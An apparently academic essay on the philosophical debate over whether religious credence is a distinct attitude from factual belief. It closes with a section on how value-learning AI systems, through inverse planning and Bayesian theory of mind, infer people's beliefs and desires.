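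Van Leeuwen calls Ty's mistake the Factual Belief Fallacy. A theorist commits it when her conclusion about the mind seems sound only because she has ignored the many true factual beliefs that bear on it. She generalizes from a property shared by the beliefs she has in view to most beliefs. For instance, Eric Mandelbaum and Jake Quilty-Dunn argued from psychological experiments that people acquire beliefs merely by being exposed to them. Van Leeuwen replies that they overlooked the beliefs people revise sensibly all day, as the banker would if an email announced a change of room.

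He names Levy's 2017 paper among the works that commit the fallacy. The charge would be fair if Levy had inferred from a few unstable beliefs that most beliefs are unstable, but his argument needs only enough context-dependent beliefs outside religion to show that such dependence doesn't require a second attitude. Levy has more recently written that nobody ever forgets that unsupported objects fall, so he can't have overlooked stable background beliefs altogether.

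Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, accuses Van Leeuwen of an opposite error, the "factual belief fallacy fallacy", which is to think that every genuine belief must closely resemble a mundane one. If beliefs are maps, Levy says, some may be like a pirate story's treasure map, with directions to walk thirty paces from the big palm tree. Such a map is vague and hard to follow, but it still represents a place. Most people's belief in evolution is like this. They may think less of a politician for being a creationist, yet see nothing wrong with a claim that a virus mutates in order to spread.

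Both warnings are sensible, but neither shows whether religious belief is the same attitude as factual belief. A person can have accurate ideas about her town and a vague idea of heaven, and take the same attitude to all of them. She could also have a vague idea that she only imagines to be true. To find out which attitude people take, we would have to look at religious ideas with clear practical implications.

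### When the implications are clear

Levy's explanation works well for the Trinity. A layperson who accepts that God is three persons in one may have little idea what the doctrine implies, so it isn't surprising that her belief has no effect on her shopping. She may leave the implications to theologians, as she leaves the details of evolution to biologists. *Believing in Shmeliefs* rejects neuropsychologist Sebastian Dieguez's suggestion that people can't really believe anything so elusive.

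Levy admits that belief in God's omniscience is a harder case, since its implications are somewhat easier to grasp. He suggests that an intuitive, humanlike picture of God competes with the doctrine. In his view, the doctrine can still be a belief despite this competition. When he watches a zombie film, his heart speeds up and he starts at sudden movements, though he obviously doesn't believe that the zombies will devour him.

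The comparison with the film causes trouble for Levy. In the cinema, his belief that he is safe keeps him in his seat, while the competing idea affects only his pulse. In the religious case, the doctrine gives way to the humanlike picture of God. If a woman regularly acts on that picture and only professes the doctrine, the comparison suggests that she believes the picture, and that her attitude to the doctrine is closer to Levy's attitude to the zombies.

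Levy would do better to return to the physicist, who reaches for a ball by intuition but still believes the theory. We count her as believing it because she relies on it when she has time to calculate and something depends on the answer, as when she designs a bridge. By an equivalent test, the woman believes the doctrine if she relies on it when she has time to think, has it clearly in mind and cares about the result. Van Leeuwen thinks many believers would fail this test, while Levy's account implies that most would pass.

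### Beliefs and "shmeliefs"

Levy makes clear in *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* that he doesn't claim content explains everything. *Believing in Shmeliefs* describes an attitude, the "shmelief", that he thinks explains some of what content doesn't. A shmelief begins as playful imagining. The person becomes so absorbed that she forgets she is imagining, and she sincerely reports it as a belief.

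His examples are conspiracy theories such as Pizzagate, which claimed that senior Democrats were abusing children at a named pizzeria in Washington. It would be obvious to anyone who believed this that the children needed rescuing, yet almost none of the many people who endorsed the theory did anything. Levy thinks some of them were playing at being the heroes of a story without realising it. He sets strict conditions for this diagnosis. The person must be sincere, and her attitude must be fairly stable and not a product of the interviewer's question. It must also often fail to affect what she does or to respond to evidence, even when its implications are plain to her.

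Many people who endorse strange claims fail the first condition because they are joking or showing support for their side. When Schaffner and Luks (2018) showed people unlabelled photographs of two presidential inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger, 15% of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's, though its crowd was plainly smaller. Levy reports that in research by his own group, 104 participants endorsed an invented theory that the Canadian army was breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. Of those participants, 68% also said that global warming was a hoax, compared with 14% of the 940 who rejected the theory. Surveys that don't screen out such answers will therefore overstate how many people believe something and fail to act on it.

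Insincerity explains much less about religion. People may tick a survey box about raccoons as a joke, but they are unlikely to attend church three times a week for that reason. Levy also thinks most religious beliefs are poor candidates for shmeliefs, because their content or competing intuitions could explain why people don't act on them. He allows that religious shmeliefs may even be common, but says the failures to act that Van Leeuwen cites would not be evidence of it.

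Van Leeuwen and Levy now agree that people can sincerely profess something towards which their attitude is a kind of imagining, but they disagree about how often this happens in religion. Van Leeuwen relies mainly on Tanya Luhrmann's research on evangelical Christians who play make-believe games to make God feel real. Levy objects that her subjects were at least half aware that they were playing, and that they were whiter, richer and better educated than most of the world's believers. He suggests that educated people notice contradictions more readily, and so may be able to keep their faith only by taking it half seriously.

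### Evidence that is somewhere else

Joseph Sommer defends the single-belief view differently. As Levy explains his proposal, the important difference is in the world, not in the mind. Evidence about whether there is milk in the fridge is local, because anyone in the kitchen can look. Evidence about a country's economy or the origin of the universe is non-local, and each person has only a small part of it.

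Sommer uses this difference to explain three things that Van Leeuwen attributes to religious credence. People disagree about religion because they have seen different parts of the evidence. They keep their views despite a good argument against them because they assume that evidence they haven't seen, or some expert who has it, would counter the argument. And they act on their religion mainly in religious places because most of the reminders to act, like most of the evidence, are there.

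Levy agrees that belief is a single kind of state but thinks Sommer has picked out the wrong property to explain the differences. He thinks the main explanation is deference. People form most such beliefs on the word of someone they trust, and they keep them as long as they trust that person more than the critic. Deference often goes with non-local evidence, but Levy shows that people can also defer when the evidence is local. All the evidence for a mathematical proof is on the page, yet most readers have to take a mathematician's word that it is valid.

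He also uses the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host then opens another door with nothing behind it and offers the contestant a chance to switch. The first choice is right only one time in three, so if the host always reveals an empty door, switching wins the other two times. Most people think switching makes no difference, and when the columnist Marilyn vos Savant explained why it does, she received more than 10,000 letters deriding her, some from people with doctorates in mathematics. Her critics had all the information they needed, but they would still have done better to defer to her.

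Deference is a good explanation of why people resist evidence. A man who trusts his doctor won't throw away his pills just because a stranger on a train gives him a clever argument, but he will change his mind if he learns that the doctor misread the X-rays. Levy argues that reliance on an authority therefore doesn't mark a special attitude, and notes that Van Leeuwen dropped vulnerability to special authority as a mark in his 2023 book. If so, one of the three properties that the 2014 theory used to distinguish religious credence from factual belief no longer distinguishes them.

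Deference doesn't explain why people leave a belief unused. People learn their date of birth from others, yet they use it whenever a form asks for it. Levy accepts that deference isn't enough and adds what he calls impoverished content. He argues that people who defer often learn only a sentence, such as "all life has a common ancestor", and connect it to little else they believe, so they don't act on it because they don't know how. This is plausible for common ancestry and the Trinity, but much less so for "God punishes theft", which a child can apply to taking biscuits without permission.

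### Szocik's objection

Konrad Szocik asserts in the title of a 2024 commentary on *Religion as Make-Believe* that factual beliefs and religious credence differ in content, not in cognitive attitude. In *Capturing Cognitive Flexibility*, Van Leeuwen (2025) calls this a false dichotomy, because every mental state has both a content and an attitude, and both influence its effects. He imagines five people thinking about Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism. Esther doubts that Smith saw the angel Moroni, Barry hopes that he did, John playfully imagines it, Sam factually believes it and Brigham holds it as a religious credence. All five thoughts have the same content, so content can't explain why Esther and Barry differ.

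Szocik could accept all this about doubt and hope and still deny the disputed claim that Sam and Brigham differ. But he weakens his position by also writing that people can adopt different attitudes to different beliefs. Van Leeuwen answers that he has been saying the same thing.

Szocik also accuses Van Leeuwen of assuming that religious beliefs always resemble imagination and conjecture. Van Leeuwen denies this. He thinks that many and probably most people in the world have a factual map and a separate religious one, but he says that researchers must investigate each community without presuming either one map or two. This policy is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because it would take many communities of matter-of-fact believers, not just one, to count against it.

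Szocik's remaining criticism is that false news stories show how stubborn factual beliefs can be. Van Leeuwen refers readers to his book for an answer. When Levy raised similar examples in 2017, Van Leeuwen replied that such beliefs do fit the evidence the person selectively attends to. Someone who reads only one newspaper may be following the evidence in it. But a believer who reads only religious books could be doing the same, so this reply can also be used to defend the single-belief view of religion.

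### Where the predictions differ

To compare the two views fairly, researchers would have to keep the content and its difficulty the same and vary only how people hold it. Van Leeuwen identifies one way to do this. If there is only one attitude of belief, it may arise from loyalty or from evidence, but it should have the same effects either way. If there are two attitudes, a belief held out of loyalty should also affect reasoning and behaviour differently from one based on evidence.

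In the table, "Levy's view" means that there is one attitude and that differences in use come from content, fluency and competing ideas. The row about a machine refers to Van Leeuwen's 2014 account of factual belief. He has since added an allowance for unintuitive contents.

| Case | Van Leeuwen's view predicts | Levy's view predicts | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an ordinary day, a believer has a simple doctrine clearly in mind, and something she cares about depends on it | She often acts as if it were false | She usually acts on it | No. Studies of auctions and the call to prayer did not record what people had in mind |
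| Believers practise using a doctrine outside religious settings until it comes to mind easily | They still use it mainly in religious settings | They use it in more settings | No |
| Two people find the same claim equally easy to use, but one holds it out of loyalty and the other because of evidence | They reason and act differently | They reason and act alike until the evidence changes | Not directly. In the verb studies, people expected a difference in invented characters |
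| People accept a difficult description of a non-religious machine and then recall a story about it | They use the description to fill in the story | They often fall back on easier ideas | Yes. Barrett and Keil's students often fell back on easier ideas |
| Some readers factually believe a sentence, and others hold it as a religious credence | Their brains respond differently | Their brains respond alike if the sentence is equally easy for all of them | No. Fondevila and colleagues compared sentences with different contents |

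## Devout believers, extremists and in-between cases

People who arrange their lives around a doctrine, and the few who die for it, are the hardest cases for Van Leeuwen's theory that religious attitudes guide behaviour mainly in religious settings. The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne base their objection on such people in *Disbelief in Belief* (2016). They argue in the abstract, which Coyne (2015) reprints in *I’m a philosopher! I haz a paper with Maarten Boudry on religious belief*, that his theory contradicts a wealth of data about religiously motivated behaviour, and that the faithful by and large believe what they profess.

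Van Leeuwen treats the survival of religious ideas after refutation as a sign that people don't hold them as facts. Boudry and Coyne answer that irrational beliefs in general survive refutation, and that clinging to a doctrine in this way suggests that people do hold it as a fact. A comparison with fiction gives their answer some support. A reader who learns that no detective called Holmes ever lived in Baker Street has nothing to defend, whereas some creationists build museums to rebut geologists. But people defend what they are loyal to as well as what they take to be true, and Van Leeuwen would say that the creationists are defending their group.

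### Fakers and fanatics

In *Beyond Fakers and Fanatics*, Van Leeuwen replies that his critics recognise only two kinds of religious person. A faker knows that he is only imagining that God exists. An example is a minister who has lost his faith but goes on preaching to keep his job. A fanatic's religious attitudes guide him in every setting and support inference as widely as possible, so they have every property of factual belief except vulnerability to evidence. Van Leeuwen (2015), in *Fakers and Fanatics Revisited*, gives Joan of Arc as an example.

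He thinks most believers are neither, and that we need the notion of religious credence to describe them. Unlike fakers, they are sincere, and they typically don't realise that their attitude differs from factual belief. In his view, religious irrationality is usually this lack of self-knowledge rather than a matter of absurd factual beliefs.

Coyne denies that he and Boudry divide believers in this way. Their reply is titled *Fakers, fanatics, and false dilemmas* (listed in Coyne 2016, *Proof that I have philosophy cred*). Some of their remarks support Van Leeuwen's reading, such as their claim that what he calls extremism is "at the center, not the fringe". But in *Maarten Boudry on the nature of religious beliefs*, Coyne (2016) summarizes their thesis more modestly, saying that religious people often really believe much of their doctrine. This allows for people who don't, and Coyne and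 Boudry even grant that Van Leeuwen's notion may fit "a certain kind of liberal churchgoer".

Van Leeuwen's main argument against them is a rough calculation. There are about 1.6 billion Muslims, and in surveys across a range of countries at least half favour a literal reading of the Qur'an. Half would be 800 million people, about 400 million of them men. If even 5% of those men factually believed that a martyr receives seventy-two virgins in paradise, there would be 20 million such believers. The Chicago Project on Security and Terrorism counted 545 suicide attacks worldwide in 2014, the highest figure on record at the time, or about one for every 37,000 of these men. Van Leeuwen makes the same point about the jihadist group ISIS, whose estimated 40,000 fighters were about 0.0033% of the world's Sunni Muslims.

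The figures show that a sincere answer to a survey does not reveal a potential bomber. They are much weaker evidence about whether other Muslims factually believe their doctrines. A man may factually believe that martyrs go to paradise and also believe that killing civilians is murder, which God punishes. He may expect to reach paradise by prayer and charity, or want to see his children grow up. Similarly, most people factually believe that a stranger with kidney failure would live longer with one of their kidneys, but very few offer one.

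Van Leeuwen also cites reports that religious people facing death are at least as fearful as atheists. He explains this by saying that their credence in an afterlife doesn't operate in every setting and leaves intact the factual belief that death is final. But elsewhere he lists encounters with death among the situations that activate religious credences, so a dying believer's credence should be active. People can also fear death while believing in an afterlife. An emigrant who is sure life will be better overseas may still dread the crossing, and a believer may dread judgement.

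The two sides also disagree about Barrett and Keil's experiments. Boudry and Coyne suggest that the students made mistakes about God because they didn't understand words like "omnipresent". Van Leeuwen replies that the word just means "present everywhere", and that in any case nobody can factually believe what she doesn't understand. Unless understanding comes in degrees, the second reply would also rule out some ordinary factual beliefs. A patient who accepts that she has an autoimmune disease seems to have a factual belief about her illness, even if she has only a vague idea of what such a disease is.

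Finally, Boudry and Coyne complain that nobody could falsify the claim that credences depend on setting. Van Leeuwen predicts that researchers who look persistently will find circumstances in which a credence is relevant but doesn't guide behaviour, especially behaviour other than speech, and says he would be wrong if they kept failing to find any. But people who are tired or tempted ignore plain facts too, so this prediction would probably hold even if credences were factual beliefs. A more revealing test is how people behave when following a doctrine would require terrible sacrifices and ignoring it would be easy.

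### Parents who refuse medicine

Several religious groups in North America claim to heal people through divine inspiration or the power of the mind. Some, including Christian Science, encourage members to refuse conventional treatment for their children. Mary Baker Eddy, who founded Christian Science, argued in 1875 that God does not use drugs to heal, because if he did, Jesus would have recommended them. The campaigning essay *Opposing Christian "Science"* mentions a January 2009 prosecution of parents who had not sought treatment for their child because they believed the child needed only spiritual healing.

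Suppose a couple in such a church have a four-year-old daughter with a high fever and a stiff neck. They sit up with her at home and pray, but they don't call a doctor. Nobody from the church is watching, and they could lose the person they love most. If they were only imagining that prayer heals, we would expect them to stop and call a doctor, as Van Leeuwen stopped playing when his friend got stuck in the mud.

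Van Leeuwen could reply that unexplained illness is one of the situations that trigger credences, so the sickroom is a religious setting. We would have to see how the parents look after the girl when she is well to find out whether the doctrine guides them everywhere. They may keep bleach out of her reach and buckle her into the car, but this may only reflect the content of the doctrine, if it says that God heals the sick and not that he prevents poisonings and crashes.

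The parents' expectations would tell us more. If the father tells the nursery that his daughter will be back on Monday, he is drawing an ordinary practical inference from the doctrine. If he asks relatives to come and say goodbye, he may be obeying a rule without expecting a cure. Parents who think that medicine works but that God forbids it will behave at the bedside just like parents who think it is useless. But if the grandmother confessed that she had secretly given the girl antibiotics, the first couple would expect the girl to improve, however horrified they were, while the second would expect no benefit.

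The parents may also think they have evidence. In the essay's hypothetical example, Christian Scientists appeal to revelation, Eddy's writings and the occasional apparent cure through prayer. Most childhood fevers pass without treatment, so a family that always prays will have seen many recoveries. Until the girl gets worse, the parents' confidence in prayer doesn't obviously defy the evidence.

Suppose they then call an ambulance. Perhaps the evidence has overturned a factual belief that prayer would be enough. If so, they should have been calm early in the evening and grown more worried as her symptoms mounted. Or perhaps they factually believed all along that she needed a doctor, and this belief has finally prevailed over a credence. They should then have been frightened from the start, and their doctrine doesn't explain that fear.

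If they never call, it is hard to argue that they treat the doctrine as something they can put aside in a serious situation. Van Leeuwen doesn't claim that every believer puts doctrine aside in this way, but he needs a way to describe those who don't.

### Dying for a doctrine

Boudry and Coyne treat the willingness to die as evidence of factual belief. Van Leeuwen treats the willingness to die rather than deny one's religion as evidence against it, since he would readily deny a botanical fact to save his life. The two arguments concern different acts. Boudry and Coyne say that the September 11 hijackers shaved and put on flower water before the attacks because they expected to meet the virgins of paradise. If this is right, the hijackers acted on a belief about what would happen and a desire for it, like the woman who goes to the fridge for a beer. Van Leeuwen considers this account naive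 in some respects but grants it for the sake of argument. A Christian who refuses to tell a persecutor that there is no God, by contrast, may not be trying to gain anything by her death.

History gives Van Leeuwen's contrast some support. Galileo withdrew his claim that the earth moves when the Inquisition threatened him, presumably without changing his mind. But when the emperor Decius ordered the inhabitants of the Roman Empire to sacrifice to the gods around the year 250, many Christians complied, and some later asked the church to take them back. It would be strange to infer that those who complied had held their faith as a fact and the martyrs hadn't. The two groups may have had the same attitude to God's existence, and differed in courage or in how wrong they thought it was to deny him.

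### Extremist credence

Van Leeuwen grants for the sake of argument that the hijackers factually believed in their reward, but he notes that "extremist credence" would be more accurate because their attitudes were not vulnerable to evidence. An extremist credence has the features of religious credence but guides action and inference everywhere, as a factual belief does. In 2014 he classified it as a mixed attitude. His later book also discusses violent extremism in connection with sacred values.

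The term "extremist credence" may make the theory too hard to refute. A woman who ignores her doctrine outside church is classed as having a religious credence, and one who follows it everywhere as having an extremist credence, so no individual believer could be a counterexample.

Van Leeuwen still makes a claim about frequencies. An attitude can have or lack each of the three marks of factual belief, which gives eight possible combinations. He expects attitudes to cluster around a few of these, with most everyday beliefs having all three marks and most religious attitudes having none. An extremist credence has two of the three. A small number of such credences would be compatible with this clustering, but if most devout people had them, that would largely undermine the claim that religious attitudes typically resemble imagining.

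Extremist credence is also hard to tell from stubborn factual belief. A man who insists that his drinking does him no harm, and plans his retirement accordingly, has the same two marks. To distinguish the praying parents from him, Van Leeuwen would have to point out that they think it virtuous to rely on God and that they defer to their church. But if the church announced that God works through paediatricians, parents with an extremist credence should call one, and so should parents who trust the church as other people trust their doctor. Boudry and Coyne can therefore say that the parents have an ordinary belief, badly supported and very important to them, and they would predict nearly the same behaviour.

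Van Leeuwen argues that his theory is economical because it only combines features everyone already accepts. For example, everyone agrees that imagining depends on its setting, so he adds no new feature by saying that credence does too. This is a fair defence of his account of ordinary credence, but it doesn't help with extremist credence, which doesn't depend on its setting.

### Balance and Immunity

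Even if religious credences resist evidence, they may not always be a defect. Nobody blames a novelist for imagining a street that never existed. Van Leeuwen's 2014 paper ends with two principles, Balance and Immunity, about which cognitive attitudes belong in a well-functioning mind. One can read Balance as requiring attitudes that guide action and inference everywhere to yield to evidence, and Immunity as exempting attitudes that guide them less widely. On that reading, factual beliefs satisfy Balance and daydreams are exempt. Extremist credences violate Balance because they guide everything a person does but don't yield to evidence.

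The praying parents show why a narrow reach is not enough to exempt an attitude. Suppose their doctrine affects what they do only at a sickbed. If immunity required only a narrow reach, it would excuse this doctrine, but their daughter could still die. A better rule would exempt an attitude only if the person lets her factual beliefs overrule it when something serious is at stake. A mother who prays and also calls an ambulance would pass, unlike these parents. But this rule depends on how a person combines her attitudes, so we couldn't apply it to a credence alone.

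### Hinges

Alberto Cavallarin and Hans Van Eyghen offer a different account of why believers may go without evidence. They compare religious credences to hinges, such as Wittgenstein's certainty that he had two hands. As Van Leeuwen explains, a person has nothing more basic to serve as evidence for a hinge, but she relies on it when she treats anything else as evidence. For example, a bricklayer who sees that she needs more bricks takes it for granted that her eyes show her a real wall.

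Cavallarin and Van Eyghen point out that people revise marginal religious beliefs, such as those about the lives of the apostles, much more easily than beliefs central to their worldview. They also deny that setting dependence is special to religion. A Catholic uses the belief that the Eucharist is the body of Christ only when the Eucharist comes up, just as she uses the belief about her own name only when her name comes up. For some people, belief in God's existence may also belong to the first map, which all their other beliefs have to fit.

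If they are right, believers have a stronger defence than Immunity would give them. Inquiry has to start somewhere, and some philosophers think it can be rational to trust a hinge without evidence, even though it affects everything else a person believes.

Van Leeuwen denies that the story of Jonah is a hinge because it fails what he calls the System for Doubt Test. A proposition fails the test, and so isn't a hinge, for someone who has a way of thinking, plausible to her, from which she could doubt it. He thinks that hardly anyone's belief in demons or in healing through prayer would pass, and that even God's existence fails for believers who often doubt God.

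The test works better for wavering believers than for the most devout. The praying parents know what doctors think but may find none of it plausible, in which case their doctrine would survive the test. It is still not a hinge, because they can support it with something more basic, such as scripture or the teaching of their church. If they have a religious hinge, it is probably that scripture or their church's teaching is reliable. This would explain how they can be so certain about something as specific as the treatment of a fever.

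The hinge proposal does more to explain the parents' certainty than to excuse what they do. Even if their belief is a hinge, it would not follow that they are reasonable. Crispin Wright, a philosopher who defends trust in hinges, limits it to cases where we have no reason to think the trust is misplaced, and the parents have such a reason when their child gets worse hour by hour.

### How many believers have one map?

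Schwitzgebel's review of *Religion as Make-Believe* describes "true believers", who have one map of the world, with God on it. Their doctrines guide them whenever relevant and stay in the background of their other thinking. When science conflicts with a doctrine, they feel bound to reject the science. Van Leeuwen acknowledges that such people exist. Schwitzgebel objects that the book gives no systematic evidence of how many there are, although its title and its treatment of American evangelicals suggest that make-believe is typical. Van Leeuwen's expectation that most believers have two maps therefore remains a conjecture.

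Schwitzgebel also thinks that Van Leeuwen underestimates weak belief. One member of the Vineyard Church said in religious company that a shock from a coffeemaker was a demonic attack, but repaired the machine and, in other company, described the shock in ordinary terms. Van Leeuwen sees two maps here, one of religious credence and one of factual belief. But a person who is 75% confident that a demon was responsible still has good reason to check the wiring. People who pray for healing and also see a doctor may likewise be less than certain that prayer will work.

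Paul Harris's cross-cultural research fits this suggestion. Even in religious societies such as the United States and Iran, children and adults are generally less confident that God and angels exist than that germs and oxygen do. But lower confidence isn't by itself a different attitude, and Schwitzgebel grants that uncertainty explains only part of what Van Leeuwen describes. Uncertainty also does little to explain the parents who never call a doctor, since unsure parents would normally want both prayer and medicine.

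### Matching a profile

Schwitzgebel's other objection is that the division is too sharp. For example, a father may be convinced that his teenage daughter has a great eye for fashion. He may overlook some evidence against this belief, half choose to hold it, and forget it in some situations. Many convictions about secular matters are like this. If religious convictions are too, there will be a continuous range of intermediate cases rather than two clusters with a few cases in between.

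This fits the dispositional account of belief, which Schwitzgebel defends. On this account, to believe something is to have a certain set of tendencies to act, feel and infer. For example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there if she wants one, feel surprised if there is none, and infer that she can offer a guest a drink.

People can match a profile in part. A woman may shout at other drivers but be patient with her children. Once we know how she reacts to everyone, there is nothing more to discover about whether she is hot-tempered. On the dispositional account, the same is true of some questions about belief. When a person has only half the tendencies that go with a belief, it is not quite right to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't.

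Schwitzgebel's account takes a middle position in an older dispute. In the 1980s Fodor held that beliefs are real representations in the mind, while Churchland and Stich suggested that a mature science would do without the notion of belief. Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski observe in *Unreal Beliefs* that hardly anyone still defends the second view in its radical form. They classify Schwitzgebel's position as "superficialism", the view that beliefs are real but not a deep part of the mind's architecture.

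Van Leeuwen and Schwitzgebel both define attitudes by what they do. But Van Leeuwen thinks people's tendencies group together because the mind processes ideas in distinct ways, an assumption Schwitzgebel's account doesn't require.

### One churchgoer, three verdicts

Ruth, who goes to church every Sunday, has a brother with cancer. She prays for him each morning and tells her prayer group that God is going to heal him. She also drives him to chemotherapy and is furious when he misses a session. She has quietly asked for leave from work in the spring in case he is dying. She thanks God when a scan shows that the tumour has shrunk. When the next scan shows growth, she cries all evening and then says that God's timing is not ours. Does she believe that God will heal her brother?

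*Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* calls philosophers "splitters" if they would see something other than ordinary belief here and "lumpers" if they would count it as belief. A splitter such as Van Leeuwen would say that Ruth factually believes her brother may die and has a religious credence that God will heal him. Her request for leave depends on the first attitude, and what she tells her prayer group depends on the second. Even if the promise of healing were vivid and easy to think about while she filled in the leave form, she would still ask for the leave.

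A lumper would say that Ruth has one belief, which she relies on in some settings and not others. She may be only fairly confident of it, or it may come to mind less readily at work, as Levy's appeal to fluency suggests. If she is 75% sure that her brother will recover, she still sees a 25% chance that he won't, which is reason enough to arrange the leave. On this view her plans should follow her confidence, so if an answered prayer raised it to 99%, she might withdraw the request. A splitter would expect the answered prayer to make her sound more certain in the prayer group, but would not expect her to withdraw the request.

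On the dispositional account, there may be no determinate answer. Ruth has some of the tendencies of someone who believes that her brother will recover and lacks others. A full description of these tendencies leaves nothing out, so we shouldn't expect a hidden fact about which attitude she really has. This conclusion doesn't predict what she will do with the form.

Ordinary usage favours saying that Ruth believes it. In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017) gave 5,788 people in 22 countries one of two versions of a story about a man named Don. Don acted consistently with the belief in question in one version and inconsistently with it in the other. The inconsistency did not undermine people's willingness to say that he had the belief. But a lumper and a splitter can both accept this, since the splitter thinks that "belief" covers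 more than one attitude.

Researchers could tell the first two verdicts apart by asking Ruth privately, in each setting, how confident she is and comparing her answers with her plans. They would have to allow for loyalty, because she may feel that giving a low figure lets her brother down. A bet would be no better, since she might think it wicked to gamble on his life. Requests for leave and other choices she makes for practical reasons are probably the best evidence.

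To test whether the division is too sharp, researchers would need to study many people, and could record how far each person relies on a range of religious and secular convictions in different settings, reasons from them and revises them when the facts change. Van Leeuwen expects most of the results to fall into separate groups, whereas Schwitzgebel's alternative is that many would lie in between. Two clear groups would be good evidence for Van Leeuwen's picture of how attitudes are distributed. Someone who prefers a single broad category could still call them two varieties of belief, but the remaining disagreement would be largely about how to use the word "belief".

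## What a system that infers human values would need to represent

Anyone who wants to help Ruth has to infer what she wants from what she says and does. A friend who heard her tell the prayer group that God will heal her brother, but didn't know she had requested leave, might not think to offer to cover her shifts in the spring. Value learners, systems that infer what people want or value from their behaviour and speech, face the same problem. The standard designs represent belief as a single attitude. If Van Leeuwen is right that religious credence and factual belief are different attitudes, these systems may need to represent them separately.

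### Reading desires off actions

In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) give the example of Harold, who walks across campus to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wants a book and wrongly believes that the library is open. But he may want the book so badly that he goes even though he is almost sure the library is closed. If he is carrying a book due back the next day, he may know that the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box.

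To choose among such explanations, a value learner needs a theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions. The usual theory is a probabilistic version of the belief-desire model. It gives the person a probability for each way the world might be, and a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much she wants it. The expected utility of an action, EU, is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The softmax formula turns expected utilities into chances of acting:

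P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b))

The sum runs over every action b open to her. The formula allows for occasional mistakes. When β is 0, she chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she chooses the best action.

The learner then uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's beliefs and desires from her behaviour. It starts with a prior probability for each combination of beliefs and desires, and multiplies this by the chance that someone with that combination would act as she did. This raises the probability of combinations that make her behaviour likely. Researchers call this inverse planning or, when they describe desires as rewards, inverse reinforcement learning.

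A weak belief and a strong desire can produce the same action as a strong belief and a weak desire, because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities. If Harold thinks there is a 90% chance the library is open and the book is worth 10 to him, the walk has an expected benefit of 9. The expected benefit is also 9 if he thinks the chance is 10% and the book is worth 90. In the second case, a learner that assumes he is 90% sure will infer that the book is worth 10 to him instead of 90.

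Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested such a model with animations of a student looking for lunch. In one, he walks past a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this tend to judge that he wanted Mexican food most and hoped to find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears. The model's estimates of the student's desires correlated at .90 with the ratings of 16 participants. The correlation fell to .67 for a version that assumed he always knew where the trucks were. That version can't explain the detour by a desire for Mexican food, because a student who knew there was no Mexican truck would not have gone looking for one.

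Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, found much the same in 73 scenarios, with correlations of .91 for the full model and .72 for the version that assumed true beliefs. They concluded that leaving one kind of mental state out of a model distorts its inferences about the others. But these figures measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy, which couldn't be checked because the student was a triangle on a screen with no actual desires.

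Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added a systematic kind of irrationality. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would also choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. Such a person may set off for a vegetarian café and give in to a doughnut shop on the way. If she foresees the temptation, she may take a longer route. But if that route passes a noodle shop that is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known about the closure.

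Evans and colleagues' model infers preferences, false beliefs and this kind of inconsistency together. Given three episodes in which someone ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, it assigned a probability of .59 to her preferring the café. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% also judged that she preferred the café. This is a narrow majority, but it shows that many people don't assume that what someone chooses most often is what she values most.

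Recent systems keep the same basic structure. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) represents an agent's belief as a single probability distribution over states of the world. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers goals and changing beliefs together from a series of actions, and *AutoToM* (2025) automatically builds a suitable model for each question. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) expresses such models in a small programming language, with statements for what an agent thinks, chooses and observes.

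A model that uses one probability distribution for a person's beliefs can represent her as mistaken or unsure, but it can't represent her as factually believing that her ancestor is a lifeless corpse while holding a religious credence that he is a hungry guest.

### Why behaviour does not settle what someone wants

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Her call makes sense if she wants the money and is going by the odds. It makes equal sense if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two explanations give her opposite desires and different beliefs about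 Bob's cards.

We might find out which is right by watching Alice when she knows what Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people behave. They prove that no amount of observation is enough without such assumptions.

The proof uses a planner, meaning whatever turns a person's desires into behaviour, including her biases and errors. For any behaviour and any set of desires, some planner produces that behaviour from those desires, such as one that ignores the desires and always outputs it. The result holds even if the learner has a full description of what the person would do in every possible situation. Whatever the learner does on her behalf, she could have desires that would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

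A learner can't work out what a person wants just by choosing the simplest explanation of her behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and they show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does and is perfectly good at getting what she wants. A third is that she wants to avoid all of it and is perfectly bad at getting what she wants. Reversing both the desires and the planner in any sensible explanation also gives an explanation of about the same length, so the learner can't use simplicity to tell whether someone likes her dinner or hates it and keeps eating it by mistake.

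These results assume a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, since an accurate account of human bias would need a lot of detail.

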